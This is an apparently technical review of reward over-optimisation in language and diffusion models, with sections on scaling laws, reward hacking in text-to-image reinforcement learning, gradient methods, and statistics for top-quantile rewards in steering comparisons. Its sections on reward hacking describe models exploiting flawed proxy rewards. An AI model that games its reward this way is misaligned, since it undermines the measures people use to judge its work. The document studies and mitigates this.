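Direct alignment algorithms train a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without fitting a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used win rates judged by GPT-4 as the gold reward and found that the formula for reinforcement learning also related these win rates to d. The formula's typical error was about half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Over-optimisation therefore doesn't require an explicit reward model, although GPT-4's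 judgement is again a substitute for people's.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, prove that the formula for the KL divergence of best-of-N is an upper bound rather than an exact value. If a model has two equally likely outputs, the true divergence cannot exceed log 2, or about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. In the four-output example, best-of-10 has a divergence of 1.24 and the formula gives 1.40. The formula is accurate when each output is so improbable that N draws rarely repeat one, as with long texts. It should also be accurate for images, unless many of them get exactly the same reward.

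Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the amount of training data affects over-optimisation. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the permitted KL divergence, the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√(min{log M, K}).

The dependence on K comes from the statistics of selection. The best of N draws from a Gaussian lies about √(2·log N) standard deviations above the mean, and its distribution has a KL divergence of roughly log N from the original. The dependence on M arises because M comparisons cover at most 2M outputs and give no information about the rest. So the permitted divergence should grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data, because the comparisons can't support gains beyond that point.

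Aouad and colleagues tested the data part of this rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and evaluated them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. With noise-free labels, √(log M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gold reward for both best-of-N and the tilted distribution. A fit to M itself explained 48% to 57%. But for the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well as its square root, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. The results clearly show steeply diminishing returns from more data, but they are weaker evidence for the exact formula.

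The theory also explains why the true reward levels off better than it explains why it then falls. Its ideal proxy is the average true reward given the comparisons, so the expected proxy and true rewards are equal. Steering towards this proxy brings the true reward to a plateau and never lowers it. The decline in Gao and colleagues' curves must therefore come from trained proxies that fall short of the ideal. A trained proxy may give an unfamiliar output a very high score, whereas the ideal proxy would give it a score near the average.

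### Over-optimisation in text-to-image models

In image models, the reward's errors show up in the pictures. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, a study from January 2026, fine-tuned Janus-Pro, an image generator that builds pictures piece by piece much as a language model builds text. They used versions with 1 and 7 billion parameters and trained them by reinforcement learning with several rewards:

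- **HPS**, a model of human preferences between images.
- **GDino**, an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are there.
- **ORM**, a multimodal language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt.
- **HPS and GDino together.**

Each reward mainly improved the metrics most similar to it. Training the smaller model on HPS raised the aesthetic scores but lowered the scores for correct objects and composition, and most metrics collapsed soon after 1,200 training steps. Training on GDino or ORM lowered the aesthetic and preference scores. Training on HPS and GDino together was steadier and produced more moderate gains.

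Training with HPS produced images with vivid backgrounds and over-saturated colours. GDino and ORM led to plain, less varied scenes with the objects in the centre. Adding GDino to HPS did not remove the over-saturation. With every reward, the models also produced structural errors, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* describes a similar split in diffusion models. Preference rewards led to recurring styles and colours, while GenEval, an automatic check for the requested objects, led to missing backgrounds and repetitive structures. The damage was typically worse with GenEval. An object check is less subjective than a preference score, but it ignores the background, so the model can drop the background without lowering its reward.

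To find out why structural errors survive training, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one with visible artefacts, and scored both images with a range of rewards. The table gives the results as rounded percentages of the pairs, ordered from the least to the most accurate reward. A tie counts as half correct.

| Reward | Accuracy | Clean image higher | Flawed image higher | Tie |
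|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 42% | 42% | 58% | 0% |
| HPS | 53% | 53% | 47% | 0% |
| ORM | 56% | 19% | 7% | 74% |
| GDino | 58% | 23% | 6% | 71% |
| UnifiedReward | 65% | 43% | 12% | 46% |
| ImageReward | 68% | 66% | 31% | 3% |
| ArtifactReward | 80% | 80% | 19% | 1% |

HPS did little better than chance, and the LAION aesthetic predictor did worse, scoring the flawed image higher in most pairs. GDino and ORM gave both images the same score about seven times out of ten. When GDino scored them differently, it was right in 46 of 59 cases. Wang, Tian and colleagues would attribute the ties to compression, because a reward reduces many properties of an output to one number and very different outputs can get the same score. When scores tie, the reward steers the model neither towards flawed images nor away from them.

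Hong and colleagues propose ArtifactReward, in the last row, as a fix. It prompts an existing vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to judge whether an image contains unrealistic artefacts, and uses the probability of "no" as the reward. They tuned the wording of the question automatically on about 200 labelled images, without retraining the vision-language model. They don't report a separate test set for the 202 pairs, so the 80% accuracy may be an overestimate.

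The training results are better evidence. On WISE, a benchmark on which GPT-4o rates the images, adding ArtifactReward raised realism for both model sizes and every combination of rewards. For models trained on HPS, realism rose from 0.45 to 0.58 for the smaller model and from 0.47 to 0.66 for the larger one. Aesthetic scores fell in every combination that included HPS, as one would expect if saturated colours had inflated them. On a second benchmark, the effect was smaller, and perceived quality fell slightly for one combination.

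In the same results, HPS training raised the smaller model's realism from 0.36 to 0.45 but lowered the larger model's from 0.55 to 0.47, so it does not always harm the images. The smaller model may have started so low that even a flawed reward could improve it. Whether a proxy helps or harms depends on the quality of the base model as well as on the proxy.

### The dispute over reward gradients

The methods in the Hong study use only the scores of finished images. Other methods, such as DRaFT, also use the gradient, which shows how a small change to each part of an image would affect its score. Researchers disagree about whether using the gradient makes over-optimisation worse.

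The suspicion that gradient-based methods are more likely to exploit errors in the reward model goes back at least to *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2024), which proposes a method that uses only the reward's score, not its gradient. The paper examined ReFL, an earlier method that backpropagates the gradient of ImageReward, a learned preference score. ReFL raised ImageReward scores quickly, but the model learned to produce over-detailed images with high-frequency noise. *Advantage Weighted Matching* (2025) also holds that gradient methods carry a higher risk of exploiting the reward, though they are generally more efficient.

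Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, explain over-optimisation by comparing it to an adversarial attack, in which an almost invisible change to an image completely changes a classifier's output. A 512 by 512 pixel colour image consists of 786,432 numbers. If a reward responded equally strongly to each of them, nudging every number in the direction that raises the reward would move the score nearly 900 times as far as a typical random change of the same size. The gradient gives that direction immediately, while a score-only method has to find it by trial and error. Fine-tuning weakens the effect because it changes the generator's weights and can't set each pixel separately.

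Kim and Sim fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 using DRaFT, with HPSv2 as the reward. Throughout training they measured the reward's sharpness, which is how far the score drops under a small, worst-case change to the image. Sharpness correlated at −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward, two held-out preference models. This is weak evidence of causation, because two quantities that both drift during training will correlate even if neither affects the other. Training on a deliberately conservative version of the reward also improved the held-out scores, which is stronger evidence. But Kim and Sim studied only gradient methods, so their results can't show that score-only methods are safer.

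Several papers report that score-only methods over-optimise too. Gao and colleagues saw this with best-of-N and PPO, and Hong and colleagues saw it with every reward they trained on. *GARDO* (2025) describes fine-tuning as highly susceptible to over-optimisation with both learned and rule-based rewards, and *Do Less, Achieve More* (2026) reports that researchers have seen it repeatedly in reinforcement learning of diffusion models. The rule-based rewards that *Explicit Critic Guidance* found very vulnerable often have no gradient to exploit.

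Details of the training algorithm also affect over-optimisation. *GRPO-Guard* (2025) studied GRPO, a score-only algorithm that judges each image against others made for the same prompt. GRPO limits its updates as PPO does, but in flow models this limit often failed to take effect for choices that had earned high rewards. Repairing the limit reduced over-optimisation but could not remove the part that comes from the reward model itself. *Explore or Converge?* blames another design choice, applying one final reward equally to all denoising steps even though the early and late steps do different work.

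Clark and colleagues, who introduced DRaFT, argue that using gradients is more efficient because reinforcement learning discards useful information when a reward has a gradient. *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching* (2026) reports consistent gains on both preference and quality metrics for three flow models after varying, among other choices, which image the reward scores and which denoising steps the gradient passes through. Such choices may also explain some of ReFL's trouble. ReFL scores a one-step estimate of the finished image, while DRaFT scores the finished image itself, so ReFL's trouble doesn't necessarily come from using gradients.

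Much of the disagreement is about what counts as an equal amount of steering. A gradient method that raises the proxy reward faster will have raised it further after the same number of steps, and will look worse for that reason alone. Gao and colleagues had the same problem comparing best-of-N with reinforcement learning. The two methods looked very different at equal KL divergence, because reinforcement learning moved much further from the base model for the same gain, but more alike at equal proxy reward.

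The evidence from ReFL and from Kim and Sim is good evidence that gradients reach a reward's errors sooner, and that they favour fine-grained noise which score-only search would rarely find. It doesn't show that a score-only method is safer at the same proxy reward, because it doesn't come from a fair test of the two. A fair test would give gradient-based and score-only methods the same base model and reward, stop them at the same proxy score, and compare the images using held-out rewards and human ratings.

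## How top-quantile rewards and their confidence intervals are computed

A chemist who steers a model towards molecules that bind a protein can generate thousands of candidates but may be able to make and test only ten. Low-scoring candidates do little harm because the chemist discards them before the laboratory work, so the upper tail of the scores matters more than the average. *Sample Efficiency Matters* (Gao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) applies this reasoning in PMO, a molecular design benchmark that evaluates each method by the ten best molecules it finds.

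The mean can favour the wrong method for this purpose. Suppose two methods generate ten molecules each, with these scores:

- Method A: 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 9, 10
- Method B: 5, 5, 6, 6, 6, 6, 7, 7, 7, 7

The mean rises from 5.1 in A to 6.2 in B and the median from 4.5 to 6, but the top-10 quantile falls from 9.1 to 7. If the scores are accurate, A is the better choice for a chemist who can test two molecules. B is better for someone who will use a single output without checking its score. Diversity collapse can produce a list like B's because the model generates one kind of fairly good molecule and no longer produces failures or rare successes.

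### From samples to a quantile

The calculation has four steps:

1. Generate n finished samples from the steered model, with n fixed in advance.
2. Compute the reward of each sample.
3. Sort the rewards from lowest to highest.
4. Read off the reward at position 1 + (n − 1)·p, where p is 0.9 for the top-10 quantile and 0.5 for the median.

With 1,000 samples, the top-10 quantile is at position 900.1, a tenth of the way from the 900th smallest reward to the 901st. Researchers also need a rule for handling failed outputs, such as strings that don't describe a possible molecule. If 200 of the 1,000 samples fail and the researchers drop them, the best 10% shrinks from 100 samples to 80, and the quantile rises even though the model is no better. Giving failures the lowest possible reward avoids this.

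Another batch from the same model would give a slightly different quantile. If we computed a 95% confidence interval from each of many batches, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true quantile, meaning the one we would get from an unlimited number of samples. The interval reflects only sampling error, so it can be very narrow even when the proxy reward is much higher than the true reward.

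### An interval from ranks

Each independent sample has a 90% chance of scoring below the model's true 90th percentile, so the number of samples below it follows a binomial distribution, however the scores are distributed. With n = 100, there is a 95.6% probability that between 84 and 95 samples score below the true percentile. In that case, the 84th smallest score is below it and the 96th smallest is at or above it, so these two scores are the ends of the 95% interval for the top-10 quantile.

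For the median, the number of samples scoring below the true median is between 40 and 60 with probability 96.5%, so the interval runs from the 40th to the 61st smallest score. Both probabilities slightly exceed 95% because ranks are whole numbers, and tied scores can only raise them further.

The interval for the top-10 quantile is usually lopsided because high scores are spread more thinly. With 100 normally distributed scores, it typically reaches about 0.3 standard deviations below the true quantile and 0.4 above it.

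Small batches don't give a usable upper confidence limit for a top quantile. With ten samples, there is a 35% chance that all of them fall below the true 90th percentile. If we allow a 2.5% risk of error at each end of the confidence interval, the 90th percentile needs at least 36 samples, while the median needs six.

For larger batches, *Applying the Delta method in metric analytics* (2018), a practical guide, describes a shortcut. It computes

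p ± 1.96 · √(p(1−p)/n)

and reads off the scores at those two quantiles. With n = 100 and p = 0.9, this gives the 84.1th and 95.9th percentiles, almost the same limits as the exact method. With n = 1,000, it gives the 88.1th and 91.9th.

### The large-sample formula

Textbooks often give a standard error instead:

standard error = √(p(1−p)/n) / f(q),

where f(q) is the density of scores at the true quantile q. The square root is the uncertainty in rank, as a fraction of the sample. Dividing by the density converts it into units of reward: where many scores lie close together, moving up a few ranks barely changes the score. The 95% interval is the estimated quantile plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

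For normally distributed scores with standard deviation σ, estimating the 90th percentile as precisely as the median takes almost twice as many samples. The standard error of a quantile estimate is its rank uncertainty divided by the density of scores at that quantile. From the median to the 90th percentile, the rank uncertainty falls from 0.5/√n to 0.3/√n, but the density falls by more than half, from 0.399/σ to 0.175/σ. The standard error therefore rises from 1.25σ/√n to 1.71σ/√n.

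Other shapes give different results. The table lists the standard error multiplied by √n.

| Shape of the scores | Median | Top-10 quantile | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread between 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Bell-shaped, σ = 1 | 1.25 | 1.71 | 1.4 |
| Long upper tail (exponential, mean 1) | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Li and colleagues report narrower confidence intervals for the top-10 quantile than for the median throughout their comparison. This is surprising because the top-10 quantile is more certain than the median only if the scores don't thin out much towards the top, which may be the case when many samples approach the reward's maximum.

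In practice, f(q) is unknown and has to be estimated by counting the scores in a window around the quantile. A wide window averages over changes in the density, while a narrow one contains few scores. According to *Applying the Delta method in metric analytics*, the problem is less serious in the body of the distribution than in the tail. The rank interval avoids this problem because it doesn't use the density.

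### The bootstrap

The bootstrap simulates a new batch by drawing n scores with replacement from the n observed scores, then computes the quantile of that batch. It repeats this perhaps 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the resulting quantiles form the interval. For the top-10 quantile of 100 independent samples, the limits are nearly the same as those from ranks. The bootstrap is more useful for quantities without a simple rank formula, such as the difference between two methods' quantiles.

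The bootstrap works badly very far in the tail, because a resampled list never contains a score above the highest one observed. About 63% of resampled lists include that highest score, so the bootstrap's upper limit for a maximum is always the observed maximum. *Causal Effect Identification and Inference with Endogenous Exposures and a Light-tailed Error* (2024) states that the ordinary bootstrap works if the number of samples beyond the quantile keeps growing with n, but may fail if that number settles at a constant.

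In *Consistency of full-sample bootstrap for estimating high-quantile, tail probability, and tail index*, Litvinova and Silvapulle (2020) prove that the bootstrap is valid for high quantiles in large samples. In their simulations, it also did better overall than the standard large-sample method. But a large-sample proof offers little assurance for a 99.9th percentile estimated from 1,000 scores, because only one score lies above it.

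Confidence intervals based on the usual large-sample approximation can also fail at very high quantiles. In simulations for *Inference on Extreme Quantiles of Unobserved Individual Heterogeneity* (2022), they shrank towards zero width and stopped capturing the true value, most noticeably with 200 observations. The top-10% quantile is much less extreme, since about 20 of 200 samples lie above it.

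Small samples can make confidence intervals too narrow even for ordinary averages. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated pass/fail results for language models with known true pass rates. On benchmarks of 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true pass rate only 92.5% of the time, and coverage was worse on smaller benchmarks. Bootstrap intervals were also too narrow, even with 10,000 resamples. Bayesian intervals and the Wilson interval, an older formula for proportions, performed well.

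A rank interval for a quantile avoids part of this problem. Researchers have to estimate a benchmark's pass rate and its uncertainty from the same few answers, whereas each sample has a known 90% chance of falling below the true top-10% quantile, so the binomial probabilities are exact. This makes the rank interval a sensible default for independent samples.

### Samples that share a prompt or an ancestor

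All three intervals are too narrow when samples resemble each other more than independent draws would. Some prompts lead to attractive pictures more easily than others, so ten images of one prompt carry less information than single images of ten prompts. Survey statisticians describe the loss with the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)·ρ,

where m is the number of samples per group and ρ is the correlation between two samples in the same group. The design effect multiplies the variance, so the interval should be wider by its square root. For a quantile, ρ is the correlation between the samples' answers to a yes/no question, whether the score lies below the quantile.

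Suppose researchers generate ten images for each of ten prompts. If scores are normally distributed and those of two images from the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, then whether one image scores above the median has a correlation of 0.33 with whether the other does. At the 90th percentile (the top-10 quantile), this correlation is 0.25. The confidence interval should therefore be twice as wide for the median, and 1.8 times as wide for the top-10 quantile, as the formula for independent images gives. The 100 images estimate the top-10 quantile about as precisely as 31 independent images would.

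*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured how much this matters for a language model's average accuracy on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems generated from templates. When the 100 test problems came from 100 templates, the standard deviation of accuracy across draws was 2.7 percentage points. When they came from ten templates, with ten variants of each, it was 9.2 points. The ordinary 95% intervals were about as wide in both cases, but in the second only 51% of them contained the true accuracy.

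The usual repair is the cluster bootstrap. For images, it works as follows:

1. Draw prompts with replacement until there are as many as in the original set.
2. Keep all the images of each prompt drawn, including them twice if the prompt comes up twice.
3. Pool the images and compute the top-10 quantile.
4. Repeat many times and take the middle 95% of the results.

*Composite empirical likelihood for multisample clustered data* (2016) tested a bootstrap over clusters on quantiles and differences between them. Intervals that ignored the clusters contained the true value of one such difference 82% to 88% of the time, compared with about 94% for the cluster-based intervals.

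However, a cluster bootstrap needs enough clusters. In Qiu's experiments, its confidence intervals contained the true accuracy 97% of the time with 50 templates, 93% with 20 and 85% with ten. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding tasks from 12 software repositories, the figure was 53% with two repositories and 0% with one, because differences between repositories can't be estimated from a single repository.

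Qiu instead estimates ρ from earlier evaluations and widens the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. This restored coverage for average accuracy to 93–98% on the concentrated designs. It did less well for pass@16, which counts a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds. Like pass@16, top-quantile rewards depend on the better samples, so researchers should test such a correction on these rewards before relying on it.

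Resampling prompts is appropriate if the results are meant to apply to new prompts of the same kind. If they are meant to apply only to the tested prompts, researchers should keep those prompts fixed and resample images within each one. To compare two methods on the same prompts, they should draw the same prompts for both in each repetition, so that differences in difficulty between prompts partly cancel.

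Samples from sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) are dependent even when they all use one prompt, since many of them share an ancestor. Even samples with different ancestors are not fully independent, because whether each was kept depended on the others in its batch. The safest approach is therefore to run SMC many times and treat each batch as one cluster. Samples from SVDD, the step-by-step selection method, don't interact, so ordinary intervals that assume independence apply for a single prompt. Using those intervals for SMC would make its results look more certain than they are.

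Running SMC many times takes a lot of compute, so statisticians have looked for ways to estimate its uncertainty from a single run. Lee and Whiteley (2015), in *Variance estimation in the particle filter*, do this by tracking which samples descend from which. "Particle filter" is another name for an SMC sampler. Their method estimates the uncertainty of averages. The share of samples below a threshold is an average, so the method could in principle give a confidence interval for a quantile. Olsson and Douc (2017), in *Numerically stable online estimation of variance in particle filters*, point out that an earlier estimator of this type becomes unstable as lineages die out. They trace ancestry back only a limited number of steps, which adds a small bias but keeps the estimate stable. A batch with only a few surviving ancestors would need a similar safeguard.

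### Variation between training runs

Fine-tuning results vary between training runs, and drawing more samples from one model cannot measure that variation. A second run with a different random seed produces a different model, which may generate a different composition most often and have a different top-10 quantile. A confidence interval computed from 10,000 samples of the first model can be very narrow and still be far from the second model's result. The same applies to sampling methods that use a trained look-ahead network, although their base model stays the same.

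*Design-Bench* (Trabucco, Geng and colleagues, 2022) illustrates how large this variation can be. Its tasks include designing DNA sequences and robot bodies. A method learns from a fixed dataset and proposes 128 designs before a separate scorer evaluates any of them. On the four-legged robot task, an evolutionary search called CMA-ES had the highest average result, 1.21, but the standard deviation over eight runs was 0.73. A 95% interval for its average is roughly 0.6 to 1.8, which includes the next-best method's 0.94.

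Researchers can include this variation by computing the quantile separately for each run, then calculating a confidence interval for the average of those values. With few runs, the multiplier 1.96 is too small because the standard deviation is also uncertain. The t-distribution accounts for this and gives multipliers of 4.30 for three runs, 2.78 for five and 2.36 for eight. Three runs therefore give a very wide interval unless their results are close together. Gao, Fu and colleagues used five runs per method and task because many molecular design methods vary a lot from run to run.

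### Other measures of the upper tail

Several other measures describe a method's best outputs, but they respond differently to the number of samples. The table gives their average values for a model whose scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Only the number of samples changes between columns.

| Measure | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-10 quantile | 1.25 | 1.28 | 1.28 |
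| Mean of the best 10% | 1.73 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| Mean of the best ten | 1.73 | 2.65 | 3.35 |
| Maximum | 2.51 | 3.24 | 3.85 |

The mean of the best 10% is about as stable as the 90% quantile when n changes, but it also depends on how far the best samples exceed the cut-off, so it is more sensitive to rare designs that are excellent or overrated. For normally distributed scores, its standard error is 1.93σ/√n, somewhat larger than the quantile's.

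*Accelerating high-throughput virtual screening through molecular pool-based active learning* (2020) compared two ways to measure a search, by the average score of the best k molecules it finds and by the share of the library's true top k it finds. The average gives credit for near-misses, but it depends on the scale and spread of the scores, so it is hard to compare across datasets. Computing the share requires a finite library with known scores, which a generative model doesn't have.

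Design-Bench (Trabucco and colleagues) reports the maximum score among 128 designs, which it calls the 100th percentile, averaged over eight runs. It gives the 50th percentile in an appendix. A method can score well on the maximum with one excellent design, however poor the other 127 are. Maximums are comparable between methods only if the methods propose the same number of designs. Because a separate scorer evaluates the designs, this maximum is harder to inflate than a maximum of the reward used for steering. But a laboratory would have to test all 128 designs to find the best one, so the measure overstates what a designer with ten tests can expect.

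*Boosting Offline Optimizers with Surrogate Sensitivity* (2025) reports the 100th, 75th and 50th percentile scores of 128 designs. At the 75th percentile, its proposed technique improved results for 24 of 66 combinations of task and method and made them slightly worse for 20. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026) compares 25 methods by their 100th percentile scores, then analyses the search paths because the final scores don't show them.

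The PMO score also reflects how quickly a method finds high-scoring molecules. After each call to the scorer, Gao, Fu and colleagues average the scores of the ten best molecules found so far. They plot this average against the number of calls, up to 10,000, and take the area under the curve, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose one method's average rises steadily from 0 to 0.8 in the first 1,000 calls and then stays there, while another's rises steadily from 0 to 0.8 over all 10,000. Both methods finish with the same average, but their areas are 0.76 and 0.40.

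Including speed in the score also helps distinguish methods on easy tasks. Gao, Fu and colleagues point out that even random sampling can reach what is probably the highest possible value of QED, a formula for how much a molecule resembles a drug. With enough calls, almost any method's ten best molecules would therefore score equally well.

The area depends heavily on the number of calls it covers. *SEISMO* (2026), which uses language models to design molecules, allows 50 calls per run but also reports results at 1,000 and 10,000 calls for comparison with earlier work. For those longer horizons, it holds the score fixed at the best value from the first 50 calls. Because those 50 calls are 0.5% of a 10,000-call horizon, the area is almost the same as the final score and barely reflects how quickly the method reached it. *SEISMO* reports 95% bootstrap intervals for the PMO tasks.

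Work on docking scores often uses the best 5% of generated molecules. *Hit and Lead Discovery with Explorative RL and Fragment-based Molecule Generation* (2021) averages the scores of the best 150 of 3,000 molecules and repeats each experiment with five random seeds. *Exploring Chemical Space with Score-based Out-of-distribution Generation* (2022) uses a "novel top 5%" score, which excludes duplicates and molecules too similar to the training data. A molecule that a model generates repeatedly therefore counts only once, but small variations on it can still count separately, so the score penalises diversity collapse only when the model repeats molecules exactly.

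*Binding Mode Matters* (2026) still uses the measure, but with a different denominator. It averages the best 5% of the unique, novel hits. A hit must dock better than half of the known active molecules and pass two further filters. If 300 of 3,000 molecules are unique, novel hits, the average covers 15 molecules instead of up to 150. A method with fewer hits can score better this way, because its weaker molecules no longer count. Scores with the same name are therefore comparable only if the papers take the 5% from the same set.

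Some recent steering work reports no upper quantile. For DNA enhancers, *VGAS* (2026) reports the median predicted activity and the share of designs that a held-out model classifies as accessible to the cell's machinery. The median is usually easier to estimate precisely than an upper quantile, but it can't show whether the best tenth of designs improved.

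## What the quantiles showed in one comparison of steering methods

Li and colleagues compare SVDD with other steering methods by reporting the top-10 quantile for images, molecules, DNA and RNA. In an early preprint from 2024, they also report the top-20 quantile, the reward that the best 20% of samples reach. In the October 2024 preprint, they report the median instead of the top-20 quantile, and add 95% intervals and a comparison with SMC. The version they presented in 2025 at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, may correct some of the preprint numbers.

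### Models and rewards

The comparison uses four kinds of output:

| Output | Base model | Denoising steps | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images of animals | Stable Diffusion v1.5 | 50 | Compressibility, aesthetic score |
| Small molecules | GDSS, trained on the ZINC-250k collection | 1,000 | Drug-likeness, synthesisability, docking |
| DNA enhancers, 200 letters | Masked diffusion model | 128 | Predicted activity in HepG2 cells |
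| RNA 5'UTRs, 50 letters | Masked diffusion model | 128 | Predicted ribosomal load, predicted stability |

Compressibility is minus the size of the image in kilobytes after JPEG compression, so −40 is better than −80. Drug-likeness is the score from the QED formula. Synthesisability is a standard estimate of how easily a chemist could make the molecule, rescaled so that 1 is the best possible value. A 5'UTR is the stretch of messenger RNA before the part that codes for a protein. Its ribosomal load is the average number of ribosomes, the cell's protein-making machines, on each copy of the RNA.

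The file size, drug-likeness and synthesisability rewards are fixed calculations. They may be poor measures of what people want, but they have no training data to extrapolate from. The aesthetic, enhancer and 5'UTR rewards are neural networks, so steering can push samples into regions where the networks are unreliable.

Docking scores come from a simulation. Li and colleagues ran QuickVina 2 at an exhaustiveness of 1, which limits how long the program searches for a good binding position. They flipped the sign of each score, then set negative results to zero. This floor would change a mean but not an upper quantile above zero. The October preprint also includes pictures of the generated molecules fitting closely in the pockets of the four target proteins, but these add little evidence if the positions come from the same docking program that supplied the reward.

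### Settings and computing time

SVDD comes in two forms, each named after how it estimates the look-ahead value. SVDD-MC uses a trained value network, and SVDD-PM scores the base model's current prediction of the finished sample. Both choose among 20 candidates per step for images and 10 for other kinds of output.

For best-of-N, Li and colleagues generated a pool of samples from the base model and kept the top 1/N. They chose N so that this took about as much computing time as SVDD, so N was probably near 20 for images and 10 for the other tasks. This counts only sampling time, and SVDD-MC also has to train its value network, for up to 20,000 iterations on the enhancer task.

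Even with equal computing time, the methods call the reward very different numbers of times. Best-of-20 scores 20 finished images for each one it keeps, while SVDD-PM scores 20 guesses at each of 50 steps, or 1,000. For enhancers the counts are 10 and 1,280, and for molecules 10 and 10,000. When the reward is learned, each extra call is another chance to find an overestimate. Li and colleagues note that SVDD-PM would ideally include protection against over-optimisation when the reward is learned, but they considered this tangential and left it out.

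SMC returns its whole batch, so each finished sample requires roughly one denoising path, compared with 10 or 20 in SVDD-PM. Someone using the same amount of computation as SVDD could run SMC on a larger batch or keep only its best outputs.

The gradient method in the comparison is diffusion posterior sampling (DPS), which moves each step along the gradient of the current guess's reward. Rewards such as file size are not differentiable, so Li and colleagues trained a small image network as a substitute. Their substitute for molecules had no gradient with respect to the table of bonds between atoms, so DPS could not steer the bonds directly. A poor DPS result on molecules therefore doesn't show how well gradient guidance works when the full gradient is available.

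For DPS and SMC, Li and colleagues tried several values of α and reported the best result. This helps the baselines, although some ranges were narrow, such as 0.1 to 0.4 for SMC on drug-likeness and synthesisability. The range for SMC on images, 10 to 40, is puzzling because an α of 10 in the tilt formula would raise a typical aesthetic score by less than 0.01, yet they reported high scores for SMC. The listed values may be on a different scale from the α in the formula.

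### The top-10 quantiles

The early preprint gives these top-10 quantiles, with no SVDD-MC results for images:

| Reward | Base model | Best-of-N | DPS | SVDD-MC | SVDD-PM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compressibility | −78.6 | −57.3 | −61.2 | – | −38.8 |
| Aesthetic score | 5.984 | 6.343 | 5.997 | – | 6.472 |
| Drug-likeness | 0.812 | 0.902 | 0.843 | 0.925 | 0.928 |
| Synthesisability | 0.803 | 0.941 | 0.849 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
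| Enhancer activity | 1.41 | 3.52 | 3.85 | 5.75 | 7.02 |
| 5'UTR ribosomal load | 0.86 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 1.12 | 1.38 |
| 5'UTR stability | −0.61 | −0.58 | −0.60 | −0.51 | −0.55 |

SVDD has the highest value in every row, but its lead varies a lot. On compressibility, one in ten SVDD-PM images is smaller than 38.8 kilobytes, about half the corresponding size for the base model. On drug-likeness, SVDD-PM leads best-of-N by only 0.026.

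SVDD-PM scores well above SVDD-MC on enhancers and ribosomal load, but below it on 5'UTR stability. Li and colleagues expect SVDD-PM to be more robust in general because it has no value network that could be badly trained. Its advantage on enhancers may also come partly from using the reward network directly at every step, since the same network produces the final scores.

DPS barely changed the aesthetic score, although that reward has a gradient. Its top-20 quantile was 5.868, slightly below the base model's 5.875. Clark and colleagues used gradients of the same kind of aesthetic scorer to fine-tune Stable Diffusion until it collapsed, so the gradient can steer images. The weak DPS result more likely comes from the guidance strength or from the blurry image estimates that DPS has to score early in sampling.

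Li and colleagues also varied the number of candidates M and found that SVDD's reward levelled off as M increased. Picking the best of several draws from a normal distribution behaves similarly. The best of 5 draws is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 10 is 1.54 above, and the best of 20 is 1.87 above. Each doubling takes twice as much computation and adds a little less than the one before.

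### How to read best-of-N

The best-of-N column describes the base model's upper tail. Suppose researchers generate 20,000 images and keep the best 1,000 (N = 20). The median of the kept images is about the 500th best overall, which is the base model's 97.5th percentile. Their top-10 quantile is about the 100th best, or the 99.5th percentile. With N = 10, the same two quantiles correspond to the 95th and 99th percentiles.

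A user who draws 20 images and keeps the best one gets slightly different results. The median of many such winners is at the base model's 96.6th percentile, because some groups of 20 contain no very good image while others contain several. The top-10 quantile of these winners is again at about the 99.5th percentile. When there are several prompts, selecting from one pool of images for all of them may keep mostly animals that score well easily, which can't help a user who asks for a particular animal.

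The aesthetic scores allow a rough check of N. In the October preprint, the base model has a median of 5.62 and a top-10 quantile of 5.98, which correspond to a standard deviation of about 0.28 if the scores follow a bell curve. On that curve, best-of-N should have a top-10 quantile of about 6.28 with N = 10 and about 6.35, the 99.5th percentile of the base scores, with N = 20. The early preprint reports 6.343, which fits an N of about 20.

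This arithmetic also gives a way to measure SVDD's lead. If N doubles, the top-20 quantile of the kept samples moves to where their top-10 quantile was before, since 20% of half as many samples is the same number of samples. The gap between the two quantiles is therefore what best-of-N gains at the top-20 quantile when N doubles. Dividing SVDD-PM's lead by this gap shows roughly how many doublings best-of-N would need to catch up:

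| Reward | Gain from doubling N | SVDD-PM's lead | Doublings needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug-likeness | 0.021 | 0.026 | 1.2 |
| Aesthetic score | 0.097 | 0.129 | 1.3 |
| Compressibility | 5.9 | 18.5 | 3.1 |
| Enhancer activity | 0.52 | 3.50 | 6.7 |
| 5'UTR ribosomal load | 0.05 | 0.36 | 7 |

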